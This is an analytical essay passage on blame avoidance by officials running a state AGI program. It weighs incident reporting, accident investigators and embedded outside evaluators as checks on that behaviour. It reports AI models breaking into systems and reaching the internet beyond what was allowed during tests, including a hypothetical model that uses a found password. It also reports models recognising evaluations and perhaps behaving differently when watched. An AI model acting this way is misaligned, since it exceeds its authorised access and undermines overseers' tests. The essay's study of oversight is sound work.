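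The director would have some way to limit blame at every stage of the model's life. The effects in this table are inferences.

| Stage | Strategy available | What it does for the director | What it does to real risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Presentational: classify the log that shows the habit | Few people can ask about it | Keeps the method from attackers, but also from outsiders who might find a cure |
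| Safety tests | Policy: approve any model that scores below a written threshold | Supplies a passed test to cite | Lowers it if the tests can find the habit and a failure stops the model |
| Internal use | Policy: call it a pilot and have a committee approve it | Avoids a public launch and a single approver | Staff may discover the habit, or the model may do damage inside the laboratory |
| Release | Policy: start with vetted users. Presentational: announce a success | Vetting shows care; the announcement earns credit | Vetting limits misuse; a hurried launch leaves the habit in place |
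| Incident | Presentational: withhold details during an investigation | The story may fade before the facts come out | Protects systems that still have the flaw, but lets other laboratories repeat the mistake |

### Training and classification

If a training log showed the model using a password it had found on another machine, the director could classify the log and would have legitimate reasons to do so. A foreign agent who stole the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run it without its safeguards. If the model had found security flaws in common software, publishing a list of them would help attackers exploit them before the software's owners could fix them.

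Officials already act secretly on such worries. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes a National Security Agency effort, amid alarm over encryption, that in some ways resembles a secret regulatory regime. Announcing which codes a model could break would show attackers where to start.

Classification would protect the director as well. In the formula for expected blame it lowers d, because people can't judge a harm avoidable if they never hear of it, and nobody has to tell a lie. The two purposes are easier to separate by asking what an adversary could do with each kind of information:

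| Information | Security reason to withhold it | Value to an official who fears blame |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Strong, since a thief could run the model | Small |
| The exact steps of a successful break-in | Strong until the owners fix the flaw | Moderate |
| How often the model misbehaved | Usually weak, though it may hint at what the model can do | Large |
| Who knew, and who approved an exception | Usually weak | Large |

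President Obama's 2009 order on classified information forbids officials to classify anything in order to conceal an error or prevent embarrassment. But that rule depends on motive, and the log does contain information about the model's abilities. The director could sincerely cite security as the reason for classifying the log and still benefit from avoiding blame.

Secrecy can delay a repair. Suppose, with invented figures, that the laboratory's staff have a 5 percent chance each month of finding the cause of the habit, and that outside researchers who could see the log would have an independent 15 percent chance. Staff working alone would need 20 months on average. With the outsiders' help, the average falls to about five. Staff may also come to accept something that would alarm outsiders, as NASA's managers accepted burned O-rings.

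On the other hand, nobody can take back a dangerous method after publishing it. If the log explained how to break into a common type of server, criminals might use it within days, and fixing one model sooner would not make up for the harm. Officials can often publish the failure without the method. OpenAI described six cases of misbehavior in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* without giving anyone the models. A summary can still mislead, as the shortened Windscale report did by dwelling on the operators' mistakes.

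Governments can keep the tests secret too. The White House finished its framework for evaluating new models by an August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*). That week, lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc" (Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). In September a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and open-source developers had largely missed the preview that big companies received (Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner wrote that which models it covers was still an open question.

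Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a developer who knew the exact test questions could train a model to pass them. But if an approved model later did serious harm, the public could not tell whether the company had failed to meet the standard or the standard had been too weak, and both the company and the officials could use that uncertainty to avoid blame.

Classifying the log would also leave the habit unchanged. Containment would do more for safety at this stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reports that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI adopted these measures after a research model gained limited internet access in September and the company paused its most advanced training for eleven days.

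### Thresholds, reviews and safety cases

Before staff use the model, the director orders safety tests. Many of them check whether it has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised to act, for example by adding safeguards. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports on the model's testing, places it between the two thresholds, "with some uncertainty".

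A model that crosses a risk threshold can still be released. In September 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model therefore required stronger safeguards.

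Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can take considerable judgment. In one test, teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on a problem involving viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the higher weapons threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but wanted to know what score would have changed that conclusion.

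Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about a different threshold, the one for AI that speeds up AI research. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 had cited the fact that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. By early November, the independent evaluator METR estimated that the speedup at Anthropic was about 1.9 times, and potentially up to three. Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

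A director who feared blame would find a vague threshold useful, because it would let them decide whether a model had crossed it after seeing the score. The director could also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the company's thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons. Developers have little experience with such thresholds, so some revisions will be honest corrections. A revision deserves more suspicion if it comes after a model has scored close to the old threshold.

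In a release review, people with the authority to block a model decide whether it can move to its next use. OpenAI requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. These reviews can have effects. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony from Zico Kolter, chair of OpenAI's safety committee, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed.

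Reviewers may work from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use safety cases. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats a full safety case as an aspiration, because more capable models behave in complex new ways.

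Anthropic's *Risk Report* has a similar form. Its argument about misaligned models rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong. A critic can dispute a single claim, which would be much harder if the report gave only a general assurance that a model is safe.

The form can also make weak reasoning look solid. If an argument depends on five independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 77 percent. The director could still truthfully say that experts had approved every step.

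### What a passed test shows

The director's model passes. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how often an unsafe model would also have passed. Let u be the chance, before testing, that the model is unsafe, and g the chance that an unsafe model passes. If safe models always pass, then

**chance that a model is unsafe after passing = (u × g) / (u × g + 1 − u)**

Suppose the chance that a model is unsafe, u, is 20 percent, and the test catches nine unsafe models in ten, so the chance that an unsafe model passes, g, is 10 percent. After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 2 percent. But if an unsafe model recognizes the test 80 percent of the time and then behaves well, g rises to 82 percent, and a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only from 20 to 17 percent. The director gets the same certificate in both cases, and after an accident most people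 would not know which kind of test the model had passed.

Models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This doesn't prove that the model behaved differently as a result. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 percent for Claude Opus 5.

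Even this doesn't show whether the tests made the model look safer than it is. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behavior, or in which direction. The tests could err in either direction. A model may behave better when it suspects an audit, but Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that it was in a simulation.

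The 25 experts AISI interviewed for the study behind *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence. AISI's later tests suggest that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had anticipated (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

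The director could also cite an outside evaluator, as Anthropic cites METR (2026). METR let the company review and edit its summary on Mythos 5.2 before approving the final text.

A director who ordered tests purely for self-protection would still learn from them, because testing finds real faults and leaves records that people can search again when they know what to look for. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during security tests, and found three break-ins. While gathering transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).

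Anthropic also raised its formal rating of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. A company that tested only to obtain reassuring documents would have had little reason to raise the rating.

But a test record can hurt the person who ordered the test. If the tests reveal the password habit and the director releases the model anyway, investigators will find the warning, as they found 18 warnings at HealthCare.gov. A director who never ran the test could say that nobody knew. Someone who wanted only to avoid blame would therefore test for faults the laboratory could fix easily, and might avoid looking for harder ones. Requiring a test in advance takes away the option of skipping it, though the test may still be a poor one.

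### Internal use

The safety tests used short tasks, so they missed a behavior that appears only in long ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem with a model trained to work for long periods. Limited use by OpenAI's own staff exposed new types of failure that its tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

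The director of a state program might be less careful about internal use, because it makes no news. If the rules required a full review only before "release", the director could keep calling the work a pilot while more and more staff joined it. A committee could approve each extension, leaving no single person to blame for the overall expansion.

Yet the danger from a misaligned model may be greatest inside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Risk Report* rates catastrophic harm from customers' use as less likely than harm from the company's own use. This is plausible, because a laboratory may let a model change the code that trains its successors, which few customers could do. Anthropic therefore reviews models before its own staff use them. A state program might review models only before public release, when failures are most likely to embarrass it, and so miss the greater danger from internal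 use.

Staff would be well placed to notice the password habit, but somebody would have to act on their reports. At OpenAI, any employee can flag a suspected case, and employees who are overruled when they think an incident should be public can appeal to senior leaders. In a state program, the senior leaders might be the officials with the most to lose from disclosure.

### Release to the military or the public

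The armed forces now want the model, and so do civilian agencies that would offer it to the public. A military release would be easier to keep quiet, since users with security clearances could not take a complaint to a newspaper. But fewer people would be looking for faults, and the model might control more dangerous systems. A public release would expose the habit sooner, but it would also let criminals try the model.

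An official who thought only of accidents would wait for more tests. The previous comparison of waiting with falling behind leaves out credit, which the official may lose by waiting. Let G be the value of that lost credit. With the other symbols as before, the official waits only if

**Δa × kₐ > Δr × kᵣ + G**

Suppose an official is deciding whether to release a model now or wait a month. Waiting lowers the chance of an accident by 1 percentage point and raises the chance of falling behind by 10 points. The official would receive 1,000 units of blame for an accident and 50 for falling behind. Waiting then avoids 10 units of expected blame and adds 5, so the official waits. But if announcing a success this month, just before a budget vote, would also earn 6 units of credit, the official releases the model.

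Weaver argued that politicians care more about blame than credit, and in this example an accident would hurt them over 160 times as much as the announcement would help them. Announcing is still the better choice for them because the credit is nearly certain and an accident is unlikely.

Talk of a race adds to the pressure. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered the American military to become an "AI-first" force, in a memo with a classified annex. In *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, Singh (2026) objects that the memo took an "AI arms race" for granted, although nobody outside the laboratories can measure who is winning. If the evidence is also secret, superiors may punish an official for a delay that did the country no harm.

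Delaying release can be dangerous too. If the director's model is good at finding and repairing security flaws, hospitals and banks will stay exposed until they can use it. An official might prefer that harm to one caused by release, because few people would trace a later break-in to the government's decision to withhold the model.

Officials can also choose a release between these extremes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two releases of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organizations must apply for Mythos, which has fewer. Copying this arrangement would reduce deliberate misuse and give the director a list of vetted users to show investigators. But the password habit could still appear while an honest user was doing ordinary work.

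### After an incident

Some months later, the model gets stuck on a task for a military supplier and uses a password it found to enter another company's network. The director can choose to say nothing while investigators work. This may protect other companies with the same weakness for a short time, but a long silence would mostly protect the director from blame, and other laboratories might meanwhile train models that behave the same way.

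OpenAI has tried to limit such delays. It aims to publish within six business days when an incident is ready for disclosure, and within 12 when it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer, and security or legal obligations can postpone the details. These exceptions are reasonable for a company, but almost every incident in a classified program would involve security, so postponement could become routine.

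State bodies sometimes disclose their own failures, as AISI did in 2026. It noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28 and had published an incident report by August 4. According to Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, AISI found faults in its own test: it had not told the agents to stay off the open internet, its monitoring was not built to watch them as they worked, and it had given them nearly impossible tasks.

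AISI also paused its riskiest security tests. By October 1 it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. It was also resuming most of its work (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). Three weeks later it published a further investigation, into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did (AISI 2026).

Even when reports are candid, officials can choose which figures to quote. AISI counted misbehavior in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports it in nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5, or 21 percent. Both figures can be correct, since AISI's total included another company's model, but an official who wanted to play down the danger from Mythos 5 would quote the 8 percent.

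AISI had less to fear from openness than the director would, because it had not trained the models and its job is to find dangerous behavior. The agents had also approached real people outside the institute, any of whom might have spoken to a reporter. If the director's model had entered only a classified network, perhaps nobody outside the program would have known about it.

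## Which arrangements protect officials only if they reduce the risk?

An official who fears blame is most likely to choose safety when the easier ways to escape blame don't work. Making one official answerable by law stops that person from passing responsibility on, but gives them a stronger reason to hide mistakes. Incident reports, accident investigators and outside evaluators make mistakes harder to hide. All of these arrangements already exist somewhere, but each has a weakness that a self-protective official could exploit.

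### A worked example

Suppose an official runs a program with a 2 percent chance of a serious accident (p). There is an 80 percent chance that people would notice the accident and consider it avoidable (d). They would give the official 90 percent of the responsibility (s), and the full penalty would be 100 units (L). Multiplying the four gives an expected blame of 1.44. The numbers are invented, and the official can make only one change:

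| Choice | p | d | s | Expected blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 2% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.44 |
| Delegate the work, with poor coordination | 2.5% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Make the work safer | 1% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Delegate, but stay fully responsible | 2.5% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.80 |
| Keep the program's failures secret | 2% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.54 |

Delegation makes an accident a quarter more likely but cuts the official's expected blame by more than half. Safety work halves the chance of an accident but leaves the official slightly worse off than delegating would. An official who cared only about avoiding blame and could not rely on secrecy would therefore delegate.

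If a rule kept the official fully responsible for delegated work, delegating it would raise their expected blame to 1.80, and safety work would be the better choice. This would hold even if the rule worked imperfectly, as long as people still gave the official more than 36 percent of the responsibility after delegation.

But secrecy would still protect officials better than safety work unless outsiders kept d above 0.4, so a rule about responsibility needs some way of finding out what went wrong.

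The most an official can lose is a job, a reputation, savings and perhaps their freedom, however many people a catastrophe kills. The economist Steven Shavell described a similar problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986): someone who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose the safety work in the example delayed the program and brought the official 1 unit of blame for certain. Their total expected blame would then be 1.72 units, more than the 1.44 for changing nothing. If 100 units is the most the official can lose, those totals are the same whether the accident would kill a hundred people or a million. Fear of blame is therefore too weak a motive for preventing the largest dangers, and someone else needs the power to stop the work.

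### A named official who stays responsible

Britain has applied a similar rule to banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since 2016, banks have had to tell regulators which senior manager is responsible for each important area. Managers can delegate tasks, but regulators can fine or ban a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

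In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system built by a sister company, and many customers could not reach their money. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to make sure the bank supervised this supplier properly. Abarca had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready. Under the British rules, the manager remained responsible after hiring a supplier, but the fine was small compared with the disruption.

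It is harder to tell whether such rules prevent failures. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the rules had improved individual behavior. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey did not measure whether banks failed less often. The safety record of Naval Reactors, whose director is accountable for almost everything, also fits the argument, but it has several other possible causes.

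The "reasonable steps" test also encourages a policy strategy, because a manager who may have to prove they were careful will want minutes, signatures and consultants' reports. Abarca's case suggests that regulators could partly remedy this by asking whether the manager checked the supplier's claims instead of whether the manager had them in writing.

In a state AGI program, a law could name one official as responsible for each dangerous decision, such as starting a training run or letting staff use a new model. It could add that the official remains responsible after consulting a committee, hiring a contractor or leaving office. However, s in the formula depends on what the public believes as well as on the law. In Hill's experiment, people blamed a legislature less when it acted through an agency that had no real choice. The public would therefore have to know who the named official was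 before anything went wrong, which would be difficult if the program were secret.

### Confidential incident reporting

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The pilots had misunderstood how low they could safely fly at that point. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

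The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licenses. So in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System with the FAA's money. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report their own mistakes or hazards they notice. NASA staff remove identifying details, add the report to a public database and send warnings about urgent problems.

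Reporters get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still put the violation on record, but it will not fine or suspend someone who sent NASA a report within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or people with another violation in the previous five years. The system lowers L for someone who made an honest mistake, in exchange for information that could lower p for everyone who flies.

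The system has received more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. American flying has become much safer since 1976, but navigation, training and many other things also improved, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed.

There is better evidence that immunity makes people report mistakes. In 2001, Denmark changed its law to protect aviation staff who did so and made it an offense not to. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

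A careful organization can look dangerous because it reports more mistakes. Amy Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied eight hospital units and found more recorded drug errors in those where staff felt able to discuss mistakes. The most likely explanation is that staff in the other units were hiding errors, though a study of eight units can't settle it. A minister who rewarded an AGI laboratory for having few incidents might be rewarding it for not reporting them.

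Immunity can protect people who deserve blame. Aviation avoids much of this problem by excluding deliberate violations, but a case from NASA's own history is harder. The manager who waived the shuttle's launch restriction six times acted deliberately and had the authority to do it. In an AGI program, immunity would make sense for an engineer who accidentally left a test connected to the internet, but much less sense for the official who read the engineer's report and let the test continue.

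Confidentiality would also be harder to keep than in aviation, where thousands of crews fly similar routes each day. Perhaps only one team would be training a particular model, so any useful description of the model's behavior could identify the team.

The body that receives incident reports should probably have no power to punish. The FAA's experience suggests that a body that both collects reports and can punish will be told less than it needs to know. The Super Intelligence Force plans to collect incident reports from the same AI companies it has warned to take responsibility.

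### A standing accident investigator

The federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the death of Elaine Herzberg and faulted both Uber and its safety driver. The board existed before the accident, so Uber and the state officials who had allowed the tests had no say in who would investigate. The Windscale inquiry, led by the head of Britain's bomb program, lacked this independence.

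Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, because investigators may need to criticize the department's own regulators. The president nominates the board's five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three can come from one party. The board publishes what it considers the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. It does not decide who is legally at fault. Lawyers cannot use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use much of its factual material.

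This separation makes it less risky for companies and witnesses to cooperate, but it does not remove blame. The board split three to two over the TWA crash near Dulles. The majority gave the crew's decision to descend as the cause, while the other two members put more weight on air traffic control's instructions. Newspapers and the families of the dead will read such a finding as a verdict on who was at fault.

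The NTSB says that more than 80 percent of its recommendations have led to acceptable action. This is encouraging but imperfect evidence, because a minor change to a manual counts the same as a new safety system. The board cannot force anyone to act. After a 1969 collision in Connecticut, it began urging railroads to install automatic controls that could stop a train. Congress required them only in 2008, after another collision killed 25 people in Los Angeles, and the railroads did not finish installing them until 2020. By the board's count, the controls could have prevented about 150 of the accidents it investigated, which together killed more than 300 people.

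An official could avoid blame by treating the investigator's report, which assigns no legal fault, as final. To prevent this, courts and legislators would have to be free to hold their own proceedings, as they are after a plane crash.

An investigator for a state AGI program would need security clearances and the right to preserve training logs before anyone could delete them. The government also should not decide alone which parts of a report stay secret, given what it did with the Windscale report. One option is to give the full version to a legislative committee.

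An investigator also learns from repeated accidents, but a severe AGI accident might leave no chance to apply the lessons. So the investigator would need to examine smaller failures, such as the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests, as seriously as the NTSB examines crashes.

### Evaluators with access

Independent evaluators can look for faults before they cause accidents, but their work depends on what the developer lets them see and publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise.

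In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. The Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Syzov (2026) gives the terms in a report for the news site InternetUA. In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and Transluce have published their conditions in some detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

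| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Laptops, offices and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Set by the task | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can remove from a report | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
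| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic cannot veto a report | What employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether it thinks a redaction is justified | How redactions or a refusal to confirm affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

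OpenAI can also ask for a delay before publication. A delay makes sense while the company fixes a security flaw, but it could keep a bad finding out of the news until after a release. A long enough delay would protect the company much as secrecy does.

Anthropic's stated terms are stronger. It encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues, while Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes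 the work but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised.

The rule about internal-only models matters most for a state AGI program. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but the public will learn nothing about it from Transluce's report. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than giving them only to the managers whose work Transluce assessed. But under the same rule, a program that kept its best models for government use could hide most of its important failures.

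Even an evaluator with good access may be unable to show its evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a broader right than it had announced in October. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers knew how much they were taking on trust.

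### Can evaluators criticize the company that lets them in?

An outside reviewer can agree with a developer's conclusion and still find its evidence inadequate. METR (2026) did so in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response. Six months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

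Neither review forced Anthropic to stop or delay anything. A right to publish affects the chance that someone acts on a finding (r in the earlier test for protective rules) only through embarrassment. Embarrassment may be enough to get a report corrected, but it is much less likely to halt a training run that a president considers vital to beating China.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each had the right to withdraw without METR telling the public. METR acknowledges that it challenged relatively few redactions because it wanted to stay on good terms with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant to the risk.

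A harsher critic, Gyges (2026), argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, which Gyges thinks would disqualify them if they were financial auditors. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to ignore its findings, since METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic on questions that matter to the company.

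A government could fix some of this with a law that funds evaluators for several years at a time and guarantees them access that the program's director could not withdraw. But evaluators of a classified program would need security clearances, and the same government would decide who got them. Evaluators who feared losing their clearances might be as cautious as those who feared losing a company's goodwill.

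### Does each outside body become a new shield?

Officials may welcome an outside body because they can blame it later or hide behind its approval. Some of the best evidence for this comes from *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2010), which examined 132 events in Britain between 1984 and 2003 after which ministers could have appointed a public inquiry. Short-term concerns about blame, the amount of media coverage and the government's popularity helped explain whether they did. A government interested only in learning would have had no reason to consider its popularity.

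But an inquiry appointed out of self-interest can still be useful. Hood and colleagues thought the two exam failures cast doubt on what critics often suspect, that ministers use inquiries to delay a problem until people lose interest. The English inquiry published its first findings a week after the government announced the inquiry's terms, and recommended regrading. Students were waiting for university places, though, so delay would have been unusually hard to defend.

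Ministers can also protect themselves through an inquiry's terms of reference, which define what it may examine. Resodihardjo (2023), in *Blame Games*, notes that the wording can leave some people and parts of the event out of the investigation. For instance, an inquiry into an AGI accident could examine the contractor's tests but not the deadline the White House had set. A standing investigator that chooses its own cases and questions removes both opportunities, which is a strong reason to create one before an accident.

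An evaluator's approval can also protect an official without reducing the risk. Suppose approval lowers s from 0.9 to 0.5 in the worked example. The official's expected blame falls from 1.44 to 0.80, even if the evaluator missed every fault. Now suppose the evaluator publishes a warning and the official ignores it. After an accident, nearly everyone would consider the harm avoidable, so d might rise to 1 and expected blame to 1.80. If the official instead acted on the warning and halved the chance of an accident, expected blame would fall to 0.90, even with d still at 1. Whether the evaluator gives the official a reason to reduce the risk therefore depends on how well it can find faults and how free it is to publish them.

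Exposure can also do harm if it leads people to hide things from the evaluator. Resodihardjo argues that people who expect to be fired for admitting a mistake will share less, so others cannot learn from it. But if the people responsible can escape with an apology, nobody may look for deeper causes. Resodihardjo draws on other scholars' work for this argument and does not specify how much blame is best. The Danish figures support the first point, but the loss of Columbia shows that heavy blame for one accident does not ensure that an organization learns from it.

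One way to get some of both is to treat people according to what they controlled. Engineers who report honest mistakes would get immunity, while the named official would remain answerable for ignoring the reports. The official would then have some reason to want bad news while there was still time to act on it, although one who planned to claim ignorance would still prefer not to hear it. Copying each serious report to the standing investigator would make that claim harder to sustain.

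More outside bodies will not always help. Resodihardjo cites the political scientist Matthew Flinders, who warns of "multiple accountabilities disorder", in which officials spend so much time answering to different bodies that they neglect their main work and make more mistakes. A laboratory director who had to explain the same incident to a regulator, an investigator, several evaluators and two legislative committees would have less time to fix the model. A shared incident record that the laboratory could not edit afterwards would reduce the repetition.
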